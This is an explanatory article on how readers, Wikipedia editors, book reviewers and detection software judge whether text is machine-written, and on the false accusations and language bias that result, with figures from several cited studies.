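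The students mostly agreed about em dashes and neutrality. They thought AI writing lacked feeling and avoided taking sides, and one mentioned its "refusal to commit to an opinion". Wikipedia editors instead looked for opinionated adjectives, exaggerated importance and a promotional tone, which came up in 13% of their reasons.

### A mismatch with the setting

Morgenstern and colleagues argue that readers often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting rather than to any fixed feature of machine prose. The idea goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that a grammatical sentence can still fail if it doesn't suit the occasion. People expect a friend to have feelings about an argument and an encyclopedia to be neutral, so a neutral message from a friend seems wrong, as does enthusiasm in an encyclopedia.

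The way people worded their reasons supports this account. They often called a text "too" detailed or "overly" formal, which implies that some detail or formality would have been fine. One student found the dashes in a casual conversation "kinda out of place", and another objected to "grammar stuff you do not need for texting someone". The account also fits the Finnish Turing test, where judges trusted a machine that wrote everyday Finnish in a chat.

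But machines may really write differently in the two settings. A chatbot often presents both sides when asked about a moral question, and tends to inflate the subject's importance when writing an encyclopedia article. The students and the editors could therefore both be describing machine prose correctly. Morgenstern and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't check whether a person or a machine wrote any of the texts.

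The account is less convincing for disagreements among the students. Two of the three survey questions it draws on named no setting, so one student may have been thinking of essays and another of text messages. That could explain why students listed both plain and ornate wording, but not so well why they disagreed about mistakes, which seems to be a disagreement about what computers can do. Other reasons for suspicion have little to do with setting. An invented citation is suspicious anywhere, and so is a stray "turn0search0", a piece of code that ChatGPT has left in text people copy from it. The researchers classed only 158 of the editors' 472 kinds of reason as complaints about a mismatch.

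The account is also hard to refute, because almost any complaint about style can be reworded as "too much for this setting". A direct test would be to show people the same message, tell half that it is a text to a friend and half that it is a letter to an employer, and ask both groups whether a machine wrote it.

The survey also raised the possibility that an accusation isn't really about authorship. It included a short argument about ghosting, or cutting off contact without explanation. One person says ghosting is never acceptable, the other replies that it depends on the situation, and the first answers, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought the reply's dashes or balanced tone had prompted the remark. Others thought the first person just wanted to win. One wrote that the accusation "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

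### How Wikipedia's list shapes the reasons

The volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup has tracked machine-written text on Wikipedia since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. The group maintains a public list, Signs of AI writing, with examples from real pages. In October 2026 its editors considered the most common signs in new text to be chatbot formatting codes, formulaic edit summaries, disclaimers about missing sources, vague claims that things are connected, and too much emphasis on media coverage.

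The list and what editors notice influence each other. Among the people who placed tags, 66 had also edited the list, sometimes adding words they had come across while tagging. Other editors then cited those signs in their own reasons. About 40% of all reasons cited the list itself.

Editors who cited the list also used a narrower range of words. Morgenstern and colleagues measured this with Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words in a text grows with its length:

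*V* = *KN*^*β*,

where *N* is the total number of words, *V* is the number of different words, and *K* and *β* are constants that the researchers fit to the data. A higher *β* means that new words keep appearing faster. It was 0.44 for reasons that cited the list and 0.60 for the rest, so doubling the amount of text would bring in about 36% more different words in the first case and 52% more in the second. The list probably supplied some of the wording, though editors who like standard phrases may also be more likely to cite a list.

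In December 2025, about 80% of the reasons named a feature of the text, such as its vocabulary or formatting. By September 2026, under 20% did, and more than 80% cited something outside the text, usually another Wikipedia page. Most of this change happened in July. Until April, nearly all the reasons that cited something outside the text cited the list of signs. From July, most cited a noticeboard where editors discuss suspicious pages and users. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited the noticeboard's main page, 1,475 consisted only of the link.

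The most prolific taggers were the first to tag pages with only a link to a noticeboard discussion, and other editors followed about two months later. They may still have read the pages. A discussion can contain detailed evidence, and if a user has pasted chatbot text into 200 articles, it makes sense to use the same link for all of them. But the accused writer can't tell from the tag alone what was wrong with the page, and if editors reached the wrong conclusion in the discussion, the same mistake may now appear on 200 pages.

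### What a shared list can do for accuracy

A good list can teach beginners signs they wouldn't otherwise recognize, such as the leftover code, and warn them about unreliable ones. Wikipedia's list has a section on "ineffective indicators", which include perfect grammar, bland prose, formal or academic writing, and a mixture of casual and formal language. The Vermont students had cited several of these. The list's editors point out that a person who mixes registers may just be young, playful or employed in a technical field.

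Editors can also update the list as models change. They now class em dashes as a historical sign, dated from 2022 to September 2026, because the newest models often avoid them. The students still cited em dashes in 2026, and these were one of the few signs they agreed on. Em dashes are still some evidence, since many people use older models, but much weaker evidence than their reputation suggests.

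As in the worked example with colloquial messages, a sign is useful only if its rates in machine and human text differ, and the list seldom gives either rate. The reasoning may also be circular, because an editor may have judged an example to be machine-written on the basis of the very sign it illustrates. Wikipedia could check the signs fairly easily, because it keeps dated copies of old pages, and text from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 is almost certainly human. Counting how often each sign appears in that text would show how often the sign leads to a false accusation.

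A public list also helps people hide their use of AI. *Humanizer*, a set of instructions that tells a model to remove the listed signs from its writing, had over 63,400 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub by November 2026, according to Morgenstern and colleagues. Readers can't use the removed signs to recognize the resulting text as AI-written, as with the five freelancers' guidebook.

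Even a skilled reader will accuse some people wrongly, and how many depends on how common machine text is. The volunteers' own guide, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, tells editors not to put too much trust in their impressions. It notes that heavy users of language models are right about 90% of the time and applies this to an editor who tags ten pages, which suggests about one mistake. But accuracy alone doesn't determine that number. If a reader catches a share *c* of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, and a share *q* of all the pages she checks are machine-written, then

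share of accusations that are wrong = *f*(1 − *q*) / (*f*(1 − *q*) + *cq*).

The table compares two groups of readers from studies that the editors of Wikipedia's list cite. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study caught 90% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones. The readers in a study of German theses caught 57% and wrongly flagged 36%.

| Pages that are machine-written | Experts' accusations that are wrong | Thesis readers' accusations that are wrong |
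|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 39% |
| 10% | 25% | 85% |
| 2% | 64% | 97% |

If only one page in 50 were machine-written, most of the experts' accusations would be false. Wikipedia editors make a smaller share of false accusations if they mainly check pages that are already suspicious for another reason, such as being written by a new user who created ten long articles in an hour. The share is much larger for a teacher who checks every essay from an honest class.

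### Accusations in book reviews

Readers also make these accusations publicly in book reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 reviews with one to three stars of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as alleging that AI had written the book. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and under 6% in every other category.

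Two of the 38 did not mention AI authorship. Two language models sorted the other 36 by the main evidence each reviewer gave.

| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who doesn't seem to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

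The best evidence in this table is mostly about facts that someone else can check, such as an author who can't be traced or a gardening book with photographs of the wrong plants. The complaints about style are much weaker. Reviewers in 2024 and 2025 called two books "AI-generated" that were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They probably just meant that the books were formulaic.

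A book's subject also seems to affect whether reviewers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that strongly criticized a book as shallow, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Some of the AI books, particularly the self-published ones, may really have been machine-written, so the difference doesn't prove that the subject misled anyone. But readers of a dull book about AI already have AI in mind as a possible explanation.

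Some reviewers also cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts expected machines to make no mistakes. One reviewer of a computer security guide considered three explanations for its prose: "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". The reviewer evidently couldn't tell which was right, and readers could easily mistake the work of someone writing in a second language for AI slop.

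### Writers of formal and second-language English

In *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem*, Natalia Kucirkova, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, describes a reviewer's complaint that she "did not sound like a human". She discusses the remark as part of the discrimination that scholars face when English isn't their first language. A single account can't show how often this happens, but a larger study has found a related problem.

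Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analyzed nearly 80,000 peer reviews from ICLR, a major computer science conference, and found that reviewers' comments on clarity were biased against authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. They also interviewed conference participants. Reviewers said they had come to treat a ChatGPT-like style as a clue to an author's background, and authors described removing features that might reveal them as non-native speakers. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* adds that such inferences may bias reviewers' judgment of the science, consciously or not.

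After deciding that a paper sounds like ChatGPT, these reviewers go further than the judges in the detection experiments and infer that its author probably isn't a native speaker of English. They may often be right that the author used ChatGPT, since it is an obvious tool for someone writing in a second language, but what they conclude about the person or the research is unfair. Such authors are also under strong pressure to use these tools. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) cites a study in which people rated the science in an abstract more highly when its English seemed native, although the content was the same. An author may therefore be marked down either for her own English or for sounding like a chatbot after using one to polish it.

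An author's name may also arouse suspicion. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed Americans press releases with the name and photograph of an invented freelancer and asked whether the freelancer might have used AI. People had written every press release, so every suspicion was mistaken. The researchers had edited half of them by hand to match what people expect from AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". The table shows how often participants thought AI had probably or definitely written the text.

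| Comparison | Suspected | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men: 42.2% | Women: 35.3% |
| Race | White: 40.2% | Black: 37.2% |
| Nationality | East Asian names: 42.0% | White American names: 35.1% |

The gap between men and women was statistically significant, but the gap between Black and White freelancers was not. The gap for East Asian names was significant in a simple comparison but not once the researchers included writing style in the analysis, so it is suggestive at best. Kadoma and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed that people with East Asian names needed help with English or were especially likely to use new technology. The result for men fits a stereotype about technology, since people don't generally assume that men need help with English.

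Writing style had a clearer effect in the race and nationality experiments, where participants were considerably more suspicious of the wordier versions. People who learned to write English in an elaborate, formal style may therefore be more likely to be wrongly suspected. As in other studies, participants disagreed about whether mistakes suggested AI or a person.

Participants who suspected AI were less willing to hire the freelancer, whoever the freelancer was. Those who were sure that a person had written the text rated their likelihood of hiring at around 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 for those who were sure that AI had written it. Some of this gap may exist because people who dislike a text are more likely to blame AI for it. Asking every participant about AI may also have made them more suspicious than an ordinary client would be.

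Kadoma and colleagues changed the names and not the English, so their study doesn't show how readers react to second-language or regional writing. Testing that would mean keeping the name the same and comparing, say, Nigerian, Indian and American standard English. There are hints that regional habits can make readers suspect a machine. Wikipedia editors gave the word "whilst", which is ordinary in British and Indian English, as one reason for tagging a page. Older models also tended to avoid repeating words, and the editors of Wikipedia's list caution that Italian schools often teach pupils to do the same.

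### Mistakes by detection software

Software also wrongly suspects human writers, but for different reasons. In a 2023 experiment by Liang and others, detectors labeled more than half of a set of essays by English learners as machine-written. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) explain in *BAID* that the essays had low perplexity, meaning that a language model found their words easy to predict. Many detectors treat predictable text as machine-written, and people writing in a second language often use common words and familiar phrases.

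Basu and colleagues tested four freely available detectors on more than 200,000 pairs of human and machine texts. They treat recall as a measure of how well a detector avoids mistaking human texts for machine ones. Recall was at most eight percentage points lower for English learners' essays than for other students' essays. Three of the four detectors did far worse on sentences in Gen Z slang than on the same sentences in standard English. Some of the published figures conflict, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain. If the slang result holds up, using slang can make software more likely to mistake a person's writing for a machine's, even though it usually reassures a human judge.

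Detection software may share a reader's prejudice against second-language writing, so running a suspicious text through it is not an independent check. Wikipedia's list advises against relying on detectors alone, and suggests asking the writer to explain a choice or a mistake and comparing the text with their earlier work. Someone whose style hasn't changed since before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 probably isn't using a chatbot to write. That is a good defense for a professor with 20 years of formal prose, but a 19-year-old student was about 15 at the time and may have no comparable earlier work.
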